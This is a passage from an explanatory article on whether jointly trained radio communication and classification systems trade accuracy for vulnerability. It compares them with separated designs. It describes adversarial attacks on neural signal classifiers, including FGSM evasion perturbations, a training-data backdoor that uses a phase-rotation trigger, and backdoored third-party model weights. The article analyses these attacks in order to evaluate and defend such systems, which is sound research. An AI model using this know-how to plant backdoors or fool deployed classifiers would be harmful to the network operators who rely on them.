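# Do jointly trained communication and classification systems gain accuracy at the cost of a larger attack surface?

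## The two designs and the places where each can be attacked

In task-oriented communication, engineers train a radio transmitter, a receiver and a classifier together as one neural network, so that the far end of the link produces a decision instead of a copy of the data. In the older approach, engineers build a link that delivers the data, and a classifier at the far end works on whatever arrives. Researchers report that the joint version classifies better while transmitting less, and many of them also warn that it is easier to attack. Checking whether achieving these gains makes a system more vulnerable takes some care, because researchers use "separate" for several arrangements and "vulnerable" for at least two properties.

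### One sensor, built both ways

The 3.5 GHz band in the United States once belonged to federal users such as military radar. Commercial networks may now use it too, provided they don't interfere with the radar, so the radar has to be detected. *Task-Oriented Communications for NextG* (Sagduyu, Ulukus and Yener, 2022) starts from this arrangement. Small sensors monitor the band, and a base station uses what they send to identify the type of signal present. In the paper's simplified version, the signal is either BPSK or QPSK. Both carry bits in the phase of a wave (its position within the cycle). BPSK uses two phases to carry one bit per symbol, and QPSK uses four to carry two. The sensor records 64 snapshots of the wave, each a pair of numbers, so the signal is classified from 128 numbers.

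The sensor could classify the signal itself and transmit a one-bit answer. Sagduyu and colleagues call this impractical, because a cheap sensor may lack the processing power and anyone who captured or hacked it would get the classifier and its answers. So the base station makes the decision, and the remaining question is what the sensor should send it.

A conventional link sends the recording itself, in three steps. Source coding compresses the 128 numbers into as few bits as possible. Channel coding adds redundant bits so that the receiver can correct errors. Modulation turns the bits into symbols, the values of the radio wave that the antenna emits. For images, according to *Deep Joint Source Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission with OFDM* (2021), source coding typically uses a format such as JPEG, WebP or BPG, and channel coding an error-correcting code such as LDPC, polar or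 turbo. Sending one symbol is one channel use, and the number of channel uses is the link's bandwidth.

To take invented but ordinary figures, the recording needs 1,024 bits at eight bits per number, and suppose compression halves that to 512. A Hamming (7,4) code, which sends seven bits for every four, raises the total to 896. With QPSK, which carries two bits per symbol, the sensor needs 448 channel uses. The base station then undoes the three steps in reverse order and runs a classifier on the recovered recording.

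The channel adds noise to the transmitted signal. The standard model is y = x + n, where x is the transmitted symbol, n is a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and y is what the receiver gets. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. The example has one SNR for the unknown signal the sensor receives (SNR_s) and another for the link to the base station (SNR_c).

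Shannon's separation theorem gives engineers a good reason to design compression and error correction separately. Suppose a reconstruction with distortion at most D takes R(D) bits per source symbol, the channel can carry C bits per use, and the link must deliver r source symbols per use. The task is feasible if r·R(D) < C and impossible if r·R(D) > C, and whenever it is feasible, separately designed codes can do it. But Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Joint Source-Channel Coding* that this guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely long blocks. For short blocks, the best joint code beats the best pair of separate codes.

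A sensor with 128 numbers to report is far from that limit. More importantly, the base station needs only one bit, to distinguish BPSK from QPSK. By Shannon's capacity formula, log₂(1 + SNR), a channel with equal signal and noise power can carry one bit per use, on average over long blocks, if each symbol is a pair of numbers. Hundreds of channel uses therefore seem like far more than the task should require.

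### How both ends train together

In the joint version, neural networks replace the whole chain. An encoder network at the sensor converts 128 numbers into two, which it sends as a single symbol in one channel use. A decoder network at the base station takes in the noisy pair and outputs a probability for each label. The literature calls the transmitted numbers latent features, and training determines what they represent.

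To train the system, the designers feed in a recording whose label they know and compute a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the correct label. Backpropagation then yields the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and training moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the gradient for the encoder's parameters requires differentiating through the channel. O'Shea and Hoydis (2017), in *An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer*, did this by placing a simulated channel between the two networks as a layer that adds random noise and has no parameters of its own. Since y = x + n, a small change in x changes y by the same amount, so the gradient passes through the channel unchanged. Their system learned to send four bits over seven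 channel uses as reliably as a Hamming (7,4) code with the best possible decoder, without being given a code in advance.

Bourtsoulatze, Kurka and Gündüz (2018) applied the idea to images in *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission*. Their method, DeepJSCC, maps pixels directly to channel symbols, with no explicit compression format or error-correcting code in between. *SecDiff* (2025), a later paper on securing such links, describes the training as treating the entire communication process, including the channel, as one differentiable function.

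On real hardware, the channel is a black box, and transmitters contain steps such as quantisation (rounding to a fixed set of values) that have no useful derivative. *Model-free Training of End-to-end Communication Systems* (Ait Aoudia and Hoydis, 2018) gets round both obstacles by alternating between training the receiver and training the transmitter. The receiver trains on the signals it gets, which requires no knowledge of the channel. The transmitter adds a small random disturbance to each symbol, receives the resulting loss, and shifts its parameters towards the disturbances that came with low losses. This method did as well as ordinary backpropagation on the simulated channels where the two could be compared, and it also worked on real radios, over a cable and over the air.

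The method makes the transmitter depend on losses reported to it, which matters for security. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Autoencoder with Noisy Feedback* (2018), the receiver computes a loss for each training example and sends it back over a link that may itself be noisy. A conventional link has no training phase, so it has no such messages.

### Three designs, often under two names

In their "separated" baseline, Sagduyu and colleagues replace the conventional link described above with two neural networks. They train these two together to reproduce the 128 numbers with the least mean squared error, and they train a third network on its own to classify the reconstruction.

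There are therefore three designs to distinguish. A conventional link followed by a neural classifier uses learning only in the classifier. A learned link with a separately trained classifier uses neural networks from end to end, but the link is trained for fidelity and the classifier is trained to predict the correct label. A jointly trained system also uses neural networks from end to end, but the whole system is trained only to predict the correct label.

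In the radio example, the second and third designs differ in more than their objective. The learned link takes 64 channel uses per recording, and its three networks have 93,606 trainable parameters in total. The jointly trained system takes one channel use and has 25,276 parameters. The joint system was more accurate at every noise level tried, but its objective, bandwidth and networks all differ from those of the learned link. The experiments don't include a conventional link.

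Other studies divide joint from separate designs differently. Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, compare a learned link with BPSK and a Hamming (7,4) code, both delivering four-bit messages. The only "classifier" is the part of the receiver that picks one of sixteen messages, as there is no sensor data to classify. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, compare DeepJSCC with separate compression and an LDPC code, and measure damage as distortion in the reconstructed data. The two studies reach opposite conclusions about which kind of link better withstands attack, but they conflict less than they seem to because their systems, attacks and definitions of failure all differ. Neither compares a jointly trained classifier with a separated one.

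"Semantic communication" refers to different designs in different papers. In the work of Zhang, Shao and colleagues, it mostly means DeepJSCC for reconstruction. *Will 6G be Semantic Communications?* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a system with one encoder and two decoders, one to reconstruct the image and one to classify it, all trained on a weighted sum of both losses. Readers who apply a finding from one paper to the other because they share the term will probably be mistaken.

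### What attackers do and what they know

In an evasion attack, which happens while the system is in use, the attacker adds a small, computed change to an input to make the output wrong. With radio, the attacker can transmit the change, and either the sensor's antenna or the base station's picks it up along with the genuine signal.

A backdoor attack, also called a Trojan attack, starts earlier, during training. Sagduyu and colleagues take some of the BPSK recordings in the training set, rotate their phase by π/5 (36 degrees) and relabel them as QPSK. Training on this mixture, the system also learns to treat the rotation as a sign of QPSK. Later the attacker transmits BPSK with the same rotation, and the base station reports QPSK. The system still labels most signals without the rotation correctly, so the operator has little reason to suspect an attack. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025)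 note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the system receives in use.

For evasion, the usual first tool in this field is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The change to the input is

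η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each number in the input, and the entry gives the change in the loss if that number rises slightly. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every number by the same small step ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The calculation is the backpropagation of ordinary training with the roles exchanged: the parameters stay fixed and the input moves. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label subtracts instead, using the gradient of the loss for that label.

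FGSM raises the loss more than random interference of the same power because its effects on the loss add up instead of mostly cancelling. To a first approximation, the change in the loss is the sum, over all the inputs, of each step times its gradient entry, and under FGSM every term is positive. If all 128 gradient entries have the same magnitude g, the loss rises by 128εg. Random steps of the same size typically change the loss by about √128·εg, or 11εg, and are as likely to lower it as to raise it. The effect of FGSM is therefore roughly eleven times as large, and the ratio grows with the number of inputs.

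*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed for speed, not to find the smallest harmful change, and that an attacker who takes many smaller steps does better. Surviving FGSM is therefore little evidence that a system is robust, although collapsing under it is good evidence that the system is weak.

How much the attacker knows matters as much as the method. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Sadeghi and Larsson carry out a black-box attack by training a substitute system, computing a perturbation against it, and using that perturbation on the target. The attack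 relies on the fact that such perturbations tend to carry over from one model to another.

For radio these labels leave a good deal out. An attacker may know every parameter and still not know which symbol the transmitter is sending at that instant, when the symbol begins, or how the path from the attacker's own antenna will weaken and rotate the perturbation. The white-box attacker in Sadeghi and Larsson does not know the message, and so needs a single perturbation that works for any message. The recipe is iterative:

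- draw a random message and random noise, add the current perturbation, and check whether the receiver still decodes correctly;
- if it does, compute the extra push that would make it fail, and add that to the perturbation;
- if the total now exceeds the power limit, scale it back, then repeat with a new message, ten rounds in all.

The white-box attacker in Zhang, Shao and colleagues observes the received signal, including its noise, and tailors a perturbation to that one transmission. Nobody outside the receiver could observe that noise, so this attacker is a worst case, which is how the paper presents it, and not a plausible jammer. Both studies can fairly call their attackers white-box, but this one is much stronger.

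### How strong is an attack of minus five decibels?

Papers give attack strength in decibels, but relative to different quantities. A value of x dB is a power ratio of 10^(x/10). Sagduyu and colleagues use the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which compares the attacker's power with the power of the noise in the sensor's recording. A PNR of −5 dB is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.32, so the perturbation has roughly a third of the noise's power. Because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, FGSM at this level changes each of the 128 numbers by about 0.56 of the noise's standard deviation, which is too little to notice by eye.

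The other common measure is the perturbation-to-signal ratio, PSR. In decibels, and at the same antenna, PSR equals PNR minus SNR. Sagduyu and colleagues hold the PNR fixed and average their results over SNRs from 0 to 10 dB. When the SNR at the sensor is 0 dB, a PNR of −5 dB gives a PSR of −5 dB, which means the perturbation has 32% of the signal's power. When the SNR is 10 dB, the same PNR gives a PSR of −15 dB, or about 3%. The averaged accuracy therefore combines attacks whose power relative to the signal differs by up to a factor of ten.

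Sadeghi and Larsson instead fix the PSR. In their comparison with the Hamming code it is −6 dB, so the attacker's power is a quarter of the signal's. At an SNR of 8 dB, this corresponds to a PNR of +2 dB, or 1.6 times the noise power. That is five times the attacker's power at a PNR of −5 dB, so the two attacks are not about equally strong, even though −6 dB and −5 dB look similar.

### Attack surface and sensitivity

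The attack surface of a system is the set of places where an attacker can influence it. Sensitivity is how much damage an attack of a given strength does at one of those places. A redesign can change one without changing the other. It might add an entry point that is nearly useless to an attacker, or keep the old entry points but make attacks on one of them far more damaging.

Sensitivity has a standard formal version. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, a survey, write the worst-case loss as

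sup over δ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

that is, the largest loss ℓ that any permitted change δ can cause in the output of the model f. Everything hangs on S(x), the set of changes that the attacker may make, and the survey insists that robustness is never a property of a model by itself, only of a model under a stated threat. Zhang, Shao and colleagues turn the measurement round. They fix the amount of damage and look for the least power that causes it, so that a higher figure means a sturdier system. Either way the result describes a particular entry point under a particular attacker, and no quantity of such results adds up to a count of entry points.

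The literature often conflates attack surface with sensitivity to attack. Sagduyu and colleagues list a characterisation of the attack surface among their contributions, and they name two places for an evasion attack, the sensor's input and the base station's. Their evasion experiment measures the damage from attacks at the sensor's input, and only for the jointly trained system. The steep fall in accuracy they found is evidence of sensitivity and is worth taking seriously. It cannot show that joint training enlarged the attack surface, because the sensor has an input with or without joint training.

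Good performance in ordinary noise does not settle how sensitive a system is to attack either. A jointly trained system meets random noise throughout its training, but *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026) warns that robustness to random channel disturbances need not imply robustness to optimised perturbations. Zhang, Shao and colleagues argue that noisy training does help, by making the decoder smoother. These claims are compatible, because a smoother decoder may make an attack harder without making it impossible.

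### Entry points in the three designs

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish between an attacker's control over data in use, training data, and the model. The rows below apply these kinds of access to a sensor and a base station.

| Entry point | Conventional link, neural classifier | Learned link, separately trained classifier | Jointly trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Open; the link delivers the perturbation with the data | Open; the perturbation passes through the link to the classifier | Open; the perturbation passes through the encoder to the decision |
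| Over-the-air signal | Open, but the attacker must first defeat demodulation and error correction; no usable gradient | Open; gradient runs through the receiving network and the classifier | Open; gradient runs through a single network |
| Training data | Affects the classifier | Affects the link and the classifier separately | Affects both ends at once |
| Supplied model weights | One network | Three networks | Two networks |
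| Messages exchanged in training | None for the link | Present if the link trains over a real channel | Present if the system trains over a real channel |

The count comes out less dramatic than the warnings suggest. Next to a learned link, joint training opens no new row, and it leaves one network fewer for a supplier to tamper with. Next to a conventional link it opens one new row, the training messages, and even that is optional, since designers who train entirely in one simulation send none. (Some systems have further entry points, such as the shared knowledge bases and networks of cooperating agents that Zhang, Liang and colleagues survey. The sensor in the example has neither.)

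An attacker can perturb the sensor's input in any design that uses a neural classifier. A conventional link does not protect against this, because error correction only corrects errors that the channel introduces, and the perturbation is already in the bits before they are sent. Lossy compression may remove some of the perturbation, but an attacker who knows the compression format can account for this.

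Training data is also a weak point of all three. Relabelled BPSK recordings would mislead a classifier behind a Hamming code just as they mislead a joint system. The learned link is trained to reproduce its input without labels, so false labels cannot affect it. In the joint system, labels also shape the encoder, so a poisoned training set can alter both what the sensor transmits and how the base station interprets it.

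Model weights from an outside supplier are a security risk in both designs. Sagduyu and colleagues describe one route through open base-station software, which runs third-party control programs known as xApps. A supplier could ship a network that already contains a backdoor but works normally until it receives the trigger. A conventional link with a third-party classifier has this risk only at the base station, while a joint system also has it at the sensor, because it runs a network there too.

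The training messages could be the loss reports that Ait Aoudia and Hoydis's method relies on, and whoever falsified those reports would steer the transmitter's training. The messages could also be model updates in federated learning, where several parties train on their own data and exchange only changes to the model. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues propose federated learning for systems with many receivers. Vassilev and colleagues name it as one of the two settings where attackers most often poison the model directly, along with the supply chain. A conventional design would have the same row added if its classifier were trained this way.

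The designs differ most in the last place to attack, the over-the-air signal. A conventional receiver converts the signal to hard bits before decoding. A small push on the received signal doesn't change the final decision until it flips more bits than the code can correct, so the derivative of that decision is zero almost everywhere and FGSM has no useful gradient. With a neural receiver, every small push moves the output probabilities a little, and the attacker can compute which push moves them most. This differentiable path from the received signal to the decision is the main addition to the attack surface when a designer replaces a conventional link with a jointly trained system.

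A missing gradient, however, makes an attack harder to compute, not impossible. Zhang, Shao and colleagues attack LDPC codes by exploiting weak spots in the code's structure. Ait Aoudia and Hoydis train through an unknown channel by randomly perturbing the signal and observing the loss, and an attacker who could observe the system's decisions could in principle use the same method. The learned link also has a differentiable path. An attacker who knows both networks at the base station can chain them and differentiate through the pair, even if they were trained separately.

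Joint training therefore adds coupling to a learned link. The encoder and decoder fit each other and the task, and the sensor transmits only what bears on the label. In the radio example, a single symbol carries the entire decision. This may make the system fragile, because the receiver has no surplus information to fall back on, but it also gives the attacker only two numbers to alter. By the arithmetic given earlier, an attacker who follows the gradient there does only about √2, or 1.4, times better than random interference of the same power, compared with eleven times at the sensor's input. Saving bandwidth may therefore also reduce the attacker's advantage, and measurement is needed to determine which effect is larger.

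## Accuracy experiments: what joint training gains, and over which baseline

### The spectrum-sensing experiment

Sagduyu and colleagues simulated 5,000 recordings of BPSK and QPSK signals, trained their networks on 4,000 and tested them on the other 1,000. They varied SNR_s (at the sensor) and SNR_c (on the link) separately between 0 and 10 dB, and compared three schemes:

- classify, then send: the sensor labels its own recording and transmits the label as one BPSK symbol;
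- send, then classify: the learned link with a separately trained classifier;
- joint: the jointly trained system.

| Scheme | Parameters at the sensor | Parameters at the base station | Channel uses per recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify, then send | 27,558 | 0 | 1 |
| Send, then classify | 33,024 | 60,582 | 64 |
| Joint | 24,898 | 378 | 1 |

These counts follow from the layer sizes. A fully connected layer with m inputs and n outputs has mn weights and n biases. The joint encoder passes 128 numbers through layers of 128, 64 and 2, which gives 16,512 + 8,256 + 130 = 24,898 parameters. The decoder passes the two received numbers through layers of 32, 8 and 2, which gives 96 + 264 + 18 = 378. The total is 25,276, which matches the published figure.

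The joint scheme was more accurate than send-then-classify at every combination of noise levels, and it came close to the accuracy of a classifier with no radio link. It also used far less energy, because it sent one symbol where send-then-classify sent 64. At the same SNR per symbol, that is a 64-fold difference in energy, or 18 dB.

Classify-then-send did about as well as the joint scheme, so Sagduyu and colleagues left it off their graphs. But it is also a separate design, which trains the classifier on its own and sends its output as an ordinary modulated bit. They object that the sensor may lack the processing power to run the classifier, but the parameter counts undercut this objection. The encoder that the sensor runs in the joint scheme has 90% as many parameters as that classifier, and the encoder in send-then-classify has 20% more than the classifier.

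Their other objection, that an adversary could capture the sensor, is not much stronger. The encoder must be doing most of the classifying, since the sensor holds 98.5% of the joint system's parameters and sends out one symbol. Sagduyu and colleagues argue that an eavesdropper cannot learn the label without the same encoder and channel conditions, but an adversary who captures the sensor has the encoder, and could probably work out which outputs mean QPSK from a few known signals.

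The experiment shows a large gain over sending the whole recording, but no accuracy gain over classifying it at the sensor and sending the result.

Link noise also limits the accuracy of both one-symbol schemes. If the transmitter has a fixed average power and the two labels are equally likely, even a perfect receiver will misread a single symbol about 7.9% of the time at a link SNR of 0 dB (the chance that Gaussian noise exceeds √2 standard deviations in one direction), so accuracy cannot exceed about 92%. At 10 dB the error falls to about four in a million, which fits the finding that the gap to the no-link case closes as the SNRs rise. Sending the answer four times would cut the error at 0 dB to about 0.2% and still use only a sixteenth of the bandwidth of send-then-classify.

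### Why sending less can classify better

An engineer could do this task without a neural network by writing each snapshot of the wave as a complex number, squaring it, and averaging the squares. BPSK symbols are +1 and −1, so their squares average 1. QPSK symbols square to +i or −i, which mostly cancel over 64 snapshots and leave an average near zero. An unknown phase shift only rotates the average. One complex number is therefore enough to tell the two apart, and one radio symbol can carry it. Sagduyu and colleagues don't examine what their encoder computes, but training pushed it towards some summary of this kind, since only information that helps tell the two apart lowers the cross-entropy loss.

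Squared error, by contrast, counts all 128 numbers equally, including the sensor's noise. If both SNRs are 0 dB, half the recording's power is already noise. A link that simply forwards the recording adds noise equal to the recording's total power, so the base station receives one part signal to three parts noise, an SNR of −4.8 dB. A trained link may do somewhat better than plain forwarding, but its loss does not favour the part of the recording that reveals the label.

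Joint training may also help because it exposes the classifier to channel noise. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022), in *Is Semantic Communications Secure?*, tested a related idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A classifier trained on clean digits did worse on images sent over a noisy learned link, because they differed from its training data. Accuracy rose when the researchers trained in rounds, first updating the link with a penalty for the classifier's errors and then retraining the classifier on the link's output.

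Each round changes both the link and the classifier, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from exposure to noise. The operator of a separated design can also provide that exposure by collecting received images and retraining the classifier on them. In the spectrum experiment, the separate classifier may already have been exposed to noise, since Sagduyu and colleagues describe it as trained on reconstructed signals. Its lower accuracy more likely came from the effort wasted on reproducing the whole recording.

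### Shannon's theorem and short messages

Under the separation theorem, a system with long blocks can compress a source into bits and then apply error correction as a separate step without losing performance. A good compressor turns the source into the fewest possible bits, a good error-correcting code delivers any bits almost perfectly at rates below the channel's capacity, and no scheme can get more information through than that capacity. The theorem might therefore seem to imply that joint training cannot help, at least with long blocks.

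But the theorem concerns compression and error correction, and gives no reason to design the link separately from the task. An engineer can compress the recording to only what the classifier needs and protect those bits with a standard code, which still keeps source and channel coding separate. Classify-then-send is the extreme case, with the recording compressed to one bit. Send-then-classify does worse mainly because it keeps information that the task does not need, so its worse performance is poor evidence against separate source and channel coding.

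The theorem also has conditions, two of which Jankowski, Gündüz and Mikolajczyk (2020) state in *Wireless Image Retrieval at the Edge*: a limit on average power, and a distortion that adds up sample by sample, such as mean squared error. The accuracy of a database search isn't a distortion of that kind. Gündüz and colleagues add that the theorem fails in general with multiple users, which may matter for a real network of spectrum sensors, though not for the single sensor in the experiment.

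Short blocks are the best-known exception. For a code that spends n channel uses and may fail with probability ε, a standard approximation to the best achievable rate is

R ≈ C − √(V/n) · Q⁻¹(ε)

where C is the capacity, V measures how much the information delivered per use fluctuates with the noise, and Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability ε. At an SNR of 0 dB, C is 1 bit per use and V is about 1.56. If the code may fail once in a thousand blocks, Q⁻¹(ε) is 3.09. With 10,000 channel uses the rate is about 0.96 bits per use, close to capacity. With 64 it is about 0.52, so a link that could ideally carry 64 bits carries only 33 or so. Over a long block good and bad luck average out. A short block has to keep a large reserve against a bad run.

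Compression adds to the problem with short blocks. *Robust Nonlinear Transform Coding* (2025) notes that a single flipped bit can ruin data compressed with entropy coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. After misreading one code, the decoder may misplace the start of the next. Designers therefore require almost error-free delivery. *A Practical Approach to Lossy Joint Source-Channel Coding* gives the example of digital video broadcasting, where the target is at most one wrong bit in ten billion.

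Longer blocks would fix much of this, but they take time to fill. *Goal-Oriented Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2025) points out that joint coding can eliminate buffering and block processing, which suits tasks such as detecting anomalies quickly. A joint link also tends to degrade gradually as noise grows, whereas a conventional link works until the noise exceeds what its code can correct and then fails abruptly, a behavior known as the cliff effect.

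### Better codecs change the result

For image transmission, the size of the gain depends heavily on the codec in the baseline. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) reports that early DeepJSCC outperformed two old formats, JPEG and JPEG2000, even when they were paired with an ideal error-correcting code. *Deep Generative Modeling Reshapes Compression and Transmission* (2024) reports that DeepJSCC trained only to reduce distortion does not always beat VTM, the reference software for the H.266 video standard, combined with the LDPC code used in 5G. The joint system has the most difficulty with large images.

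*Feature Importance-Aware Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2025) contains an unusually direct comparison on photographs at an SNR of 10 dB. The separated systems use a rate-2/3 LDPC code and 16-QAM, which carries four bits per symbol. The table gives each system's change in channel uses relative to JPEG2000 at the same image quality. PSNR is based on squared pixel error, and MS-SSIM compares the structure of the original and reconstructed images at several scales.

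| System | At equal PSNR | At equal MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, separated | +63% | +22% |
| BPG, separated | −35% | −42% |
| VTM, separated | −49% | −54% |
| Joint | −32% | −64% |

VTM does better on pixel error, and the joint system does better on structure. The separated systems might improve further with a better code, since theirs carries 2.67 bits per use on a channel with a capacity of 3.46. However, they are slower. VTM took 58 seconds per image and the joint system took 0.24 seconds, although VTM ran on a CPU and the joint system ran on a GPU.

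Some researchers now argue that separate source and channel coding outperforms joint coding when its components are modern. In *Separate Source Channel Coding Is Still What You Need*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) compressed text from the European Parliament with GPT-2, a small language model. The model predicts each next word fragment, and an arithmetic coder turns well-predicted text into very few bits. An LDPC code then protects the bits, and a neural network helps decode them. At equal total energy, this system recovered text more accurately than DeepSC, a well-known joint system, on a channel with Gaussian noise. On a fading channel, where signal strength varies, it scored worse than DeepSC at low SNR on one measure of preserved meaning.

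The comparison depends heavily on how Ren and colleagues count energy. They assume that sending a 16-bit number takes 16 times the energy of sending one bit, or 12 dB more. The joint systems look better under the usual comparison by SNR. The energy assumption is debatable, because an analog joint link can send a number as the amplitude of one symbol instead of as 16 bits. Both ends must also run a model with 124 million parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as the whole spectrum-sensing system. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that joint coding may still have merits when the goal is to complete a task.

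The same group extended the argument to images. *Adapting Diffusion Language Models for Lossless Pixel-Level Image Transmission* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces GPT-2's left-to-right prediction with a diffusion model, which fills in many missing pixel values at once. In one example at 0 dB, with equal communication budgets, the group's separated system reached a PSNR of 41.7 dB and DeepJSCC reached 25.3 dB. Another separated system, with a different learned compressor but the same channel protection, reached 17.5 dB. It reproduced the first part of the image well, but the parts after the first bit errors failed to decode. In this example, joint coding looks far better or far worse than separation depending on which of the two separated systems is the baseline.

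Older codecs remain common as baselines. *Effective Depth in Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) compares its joint system with BPG and JPEG, though it chooses the best modulation and code for them at each SNR. Other systems are only partly joint. *From Semantic to Token Communication* (2026), a review, describes D²-JSCC, which keeps compression and channel coding as separate digital steps but optimises their rates together. According to the review, this hybrid produces less distortion than either separate coding or analog joint coding.

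All these experiments measure how well the receiver recovers an image or text. A codec with the highest PSNR may still waste most of its bits on detail that a classifier does not use.

### Classification and retrieval

Many recent papers on classification compare joint systems with one another. *Less Signals, More Understanding* (2025) tests its image classifier against other learned joint schemes, and *Multi-Rate Task-Oriented Communication for Multi-Edge Cooperative Inference* (2025) uses fixed-rate variants of its own framework. *Agent-Native Task-Oriented Communication with Joint Token Compression Coding and Modulation* (2026) reports higher task accuracy than all its benchmarks at every SNR, using 2,056 channel symbols, and attributes the gain to training jointly with the task. One benchmark rounds a joint encoder's output to eight bits per number and sends it with 16-QAM. These comparisons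 help a designer who has already chosen joint training, but they give little evidence of how joint training compares with a task-trained compressor followed by a strong code.

Wang, Olsson and colleagues (2025) test the question more directly in *Deep Semantic Inference over the Air*. They placed a noisy channel at different points inside an image classifier and trained the whole network through it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 1,024 transmitted numbers and an SNR of 5 dB, accuracy was 56.0% when the channel carried the raw image. It rose to 77.5% with the channel at the best point inside the network, compared with 77.9% with no channel. However, the raw-image baseline sent the image as analog numbers, without a codec or error correction.

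Sending the network's final output gave only 61.9%, much less than a conventional link would have achieved. A choice among 100 classes needs seven bits, and at 5 dB, 1,024 real-valued channel uses can carry about 1,050 bits. Even repeating each bit more than a hundred times would deliver the label almost without error. A device able to run the whole classifier could therefore get very nearly the 77.9% over a conventional link, so joint training is useful when the device can't run the whole classifier.

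Retrieval is a better test because the device cannot complete the task alone. In the study by Jankowski and colleagues, a camera photographs a person or a vehicle, and a server looks for the same one in a large database. The separated system is a strong baseline. Its network extracts features (numbers that describe the image) and compresses them under a loss that combines identification errors with the number of bits. Jankowski and colleagues then assume an ideal channel code that delivers bits at capacity. The joint system maps features directly to 64 channel symbols.

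The joint system was more accurate than the separated system at every SNR tested, on two pedestrian datasets and one vehicle dataset. On one of the pedestrian datasets, it came close to noiseless accuracy at about 10 dB, while the separated system had not reached that level at 15 dB. The joint system was also more accurate on slowly fading channels, even when only the separated system had channel state information.

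This is the strongest evidence here that joint coding can help with a task. It is more striking because the separated system uses an ideal code, which has no penalty for short blocks. The joint system's advantage must then come from something else, probably the separated system's weak compression. The separated system rounds each number on its own and uses one probability model for all of them, so a better compressor might close some of the gap. A simpler joint design, with no decoder network at the server, did worse than the separated system on vehicles at 10 dB.

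Jankowski and colleagues also compared training methods. Their best version trained the feature extractor first, then trained the link to reproduce the features, and finally trained everything together for identification. It beat a version that stopped before the joint step. This comparison isolates the effect of joint training better than the spectrum experiment does, because the networks and bandwidth stay fixed, although the extra training time may account for part of the gain. Training everything together from the start, as Sagduyu and colleagues do, gave the worst result of the versions with a joint step. The best version spent about 23 of its 53 minutes of training on the parts separately.

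## Test-time attacks on jointly trained classifiers

Most of the concern about joint training comes from experiments in which researchers attack one system and compare the damage with that of random noise. These experiments can show that the system is fragile, but to show that joint training made it fragile, the researchers would have to run the same attack on a separated system. None of the studies below includes that comparison. Zhang and colleagues, who did compare DeepJSCC with conventional codes, call the belief that learned systems are more vulnerable a deeply ingrained assumption.

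### The spectrum sensor under FGSM

In 2022 Sagduyu and colleagues attacked their own spectrum-sensing system by adding FGSM perturbations to the 128 numbers that the sensor records. In the targeted version, the attacker tries to get BPSK signals classified as QPSK. In the non-targeted version, any misclassification counts as a success, and the accuracy is an average over both signal types. As a control, they added Gaussian noise of limited power instead.

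| Perturbation | PNR | Accuracy, targeted attack | Accuracy, non-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −5 dB | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| FGSM | −3 dB | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| FGSM | −1 dB | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| FGSM | 0 dB | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian noise | −5 dB | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Random guessing would score 0.5, so the attacked system does much worse than chance. An attack at −5 dB already does most of the damage, and tripling the attacker's power adds little.

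The targeted and non-targeted columns overlap because there are only two labels. A non-targeted attack on a BPSK signal can only push it towards QPSK, which is what the targeted attack does. If BPSK and QPSK signals are equally common, the accuracy on QPSK signals alone must be about 0.35 at −5 dB and 0.25 at 0 dB. Sagduyu and colleagues also note that BPSK signals are easier to disguise than QPSK signals.

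At the highest attack powers, any classifier would lose some accuracy. Suppose the attacker rotates each BPSK symbol by 45 degrees in a random direction, turning the two BPSK points, +1 and −1, into the four points of QPSK. Each rotation moves a symbol by 2·sin(22.5°), or 0.77 times its amplitude, which takes 59% of the signal's power, a PSR of −2.3 dB. When the sensor's SNR is 0 dB, an attacker at a PNR of 0 dB has more than enough power to do this. FGSM doesn't rotate symbols this way, but an attacker with the same power budget could, and a classifier that then reported QPSK would be correctly identifying the signal it received. At a PNR of −5 dB, the attacker never has more than 32% of the signal's power, which is too little to rotate every symbol by 45 degrees. The accuracies of 0.19 and 0.27 are therefore better evidence of real sensitivity than the lower figures beneath them.

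The attacker in this experiment also knows the recording and every parameter of both networks. Sagduyu and colleagues add the perturbation directly to the recording, so the attacker avoids the timing and channel problems a real radio attacker would face.

The experiment did not include an attack on send-then-classify, the separated baseline, so it shows that the joint system is vulnerable but not that it is more vulnerable than a separated one. The baseline would probably be vulnerable too, because its link would transmit the perturbation along with the recording. Classify-then-send would have been an even simpler control, since its classifier runs at the sensor and takes the same 128 numbers as input.

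The Gaussian control doesn't fill this gap. Sagduyu and colleagues cite earlier work in which such perturbations hurt ordinary radio-signal classifiers far more than Gaussian jamming did.

### Two entry points at once

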